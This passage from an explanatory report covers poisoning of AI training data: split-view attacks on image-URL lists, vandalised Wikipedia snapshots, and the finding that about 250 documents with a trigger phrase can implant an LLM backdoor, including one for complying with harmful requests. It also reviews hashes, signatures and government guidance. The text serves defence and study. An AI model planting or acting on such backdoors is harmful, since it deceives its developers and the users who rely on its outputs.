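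They looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures differed from the originals, but nothing in a sample of a few thousand domains looked malicious. Ordinary changes can therefore leave a caption that no longer matches its picture, even without an attacker.

Data sets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia have a related weakness. If a page contains a false edit when it is captured, the edit stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles. Bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

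Six of the ten image collections now publish a hash of each picture, a code that shows whether the file has changed, and the most popular download tool has an option to check it. But hashes help only if people check them. Two older face collections already had hashes, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. Three large collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

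For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

### A near-constant number of documents

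Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained separate versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. Into each data set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. These were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. They ran every combination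 three times, training 72 models in total.

All the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model when it was trained on the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

One possible reason is that a cue's reliability depends only on the examples that contain it. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the data, gibberish always follows it, however much other text the data contains. Souly and colleagues also point to evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

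The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

This makes random sampling a poor defence. If the documents used to train the largest model averaged 1,000 tokens, the 250 poisoned ones would be about one in a million. A reviewer would need to read about 3 million random documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

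However, the figure of 250 may not apply generally. Writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples. The false claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiments typically needed thousands of documents, although those experiments used a different model and a later stage of training. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch was also small by current standards.

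The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the results don't show how many would get past a quality filter, which might easily reject pages of random tokens. They also didn't test whether a backdoor learned in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### What each record proves

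Developers can keep several kinds of records about where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. Each can reveal a different kind of tampering:

| What happened | Record that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced a picture after collection | Content hash |
| Someone changed a caption in a copy of the list | Signature on the list |
| An insider with a valid key changed a caption | Log of changes |
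| The maintainer gave different users different lists | Public log |
| Someone edited a picture before collection | Content credentials, if the file has them |
| The caption was false from the start | None of these |

A content hash is a short code that software computes from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel of an image changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that a file is identical to the one that was hashed.

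This helps only if the original hash predates the tampering. COYO-700M, another list of image URLs, took nearly a year to collect. On the day it was released, an attacker could have bought domains serving 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. A developer should therefore compute each hash when the crawler fetches the file. The hash must also cover the image itself. LAION once released hashes of its URLs and captions, which couldn't reveal a changed image.

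Requiring pictures to match their original hashes exactly can discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. The check would therefore discard 62% of the available pictures, many of which may only have been resized or saved in another format. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a different picture that still matches.

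A digital signature adds a person or organisation to the record. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that a caption or label is true. If the forum's moderators signed their "Verified" tags, the 50 tags on bad answers would have valid signatures too.

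A change log records each addition, correction and deletion. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence. It proves which changes people recorded and in what order, but not that the changes were right or that the data were sound before the first entry. If the log is public, users can also confirm that everyone received the same version. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs for data sets, modelled on those for the certificates that identify websites.

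Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a picture or other media file. They can include who made the file, what tools were used and how it was later edited, so they may cover its history before any crawler found it. They show what the signer recorded, but the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) points out that they can't establish that the content is true. A genuine, unedited photograph can still have a false caption. Missing credentials don't prove tampering, because the creator may never have added any.

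### The 2025 joint guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance treats poor metadata as a security risk under the heading "bad data statements". A data statement describes a data set so that users can judge how far results might generalise and what biases to expect. People may misinterpret the data if this information is missing, and an attacker who changes it also puts the security of the AI system at risk.

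The agencies recommend three controls:

- **Management:** keep metadata well documented, complete, accurate and secure.
- **Validation:** check that metadata is complete and consistent before training.
- **Enrichment:** fill gaps using reference data or trusted outside sources.

These controls would catch an empty date field or a nonexistent language code, but they could easily miss mC4's false "Hawaiian" tags, which were present and in the right format. Developers therefore still have to compare fields with the content. Enrichment can also spread mistakes in the reference data, such as a wrong licence copied from one bundle to another.

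The guidance is more specific about protecting data from later changes. It recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. If someone permanently resizes or crops a picture, the new version should get its own entry. Developers should also verify the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. If an attacker takes over an employee's account, these records can help identify every caption the account changed.

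Souly and colleagues' results seem to weaken the agencies' suggestion to add clean data, including variations of existing examples, to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are only a few. Only 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, and 20 times as much clean text didn't prevent it. Making variations of every example could also multiply any undetected poisoned ones. Clean examples that contain the trigger would directly contradict the poisoned pattern, but a defender usually doesn't know the trigger.

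### The gap in filtering

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Sherman (2025) argues that existing security practice covers many risks to AI data but doesn't adequately address poisoning. Encryption, access controls and monitoring can help stop someone from stealing a data set or breaking into the system that stores it, but an attacker who poisons web pages doesn't need to break in, because the developer's own crawler collects them. Sherman concludes that developers also need ways to filter out poisoned examples.

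Sherman's argument is strongest for data poisoned before collection. Hashes, an established security tool, do detect pictures swapped afterwards, provided users check the hashes. The joint guidance largely supports Sherman's case on content that was false from the start. It recommends filtering and looking for statistical anomalies, but says that prescribing exact methods is currently impractical and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". It also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid using it for now.

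The guidance includes a suggestion from Carlini and colleagues to trust a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. However, sites may copy captions from one another, as they do licences, and the rule would discard most pictures that appear on only one site, such as a small community's own photographs.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, first published newer official guidance in October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined a revision in March 2026. According to the directorate's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the revision added advice on quarantining and testing data. Organisations should keep outside data on isolated systems, scan it automatically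 for problems such as poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes.

The full text, in the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also explains that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before a source published its data. It describes tools for tracking a data set's whole history as still in development. It doesn't explain how an automated scan would recognise poisoned text that looks ordinary, so the gap Sherman identified remains.

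The same guidance suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating when their outputs disagree. Souly and colleagues' results suggest this could help. If a developer randomly split a data set containing 250 poisoned documents into five parts, each model would train on about 50 of them, and even 100 were too few in the experiments. An attacker could respond by planting five times as many. The method also requires training extra models, and the guidance says it may be impractical where the risk is low.

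It is unclear how often such attacks happen. The 2026 guidance says that adversaries are already poisoning training data. Its source, the 2025 joint guidance, says malicious actors use poisoning but describes no particular case.
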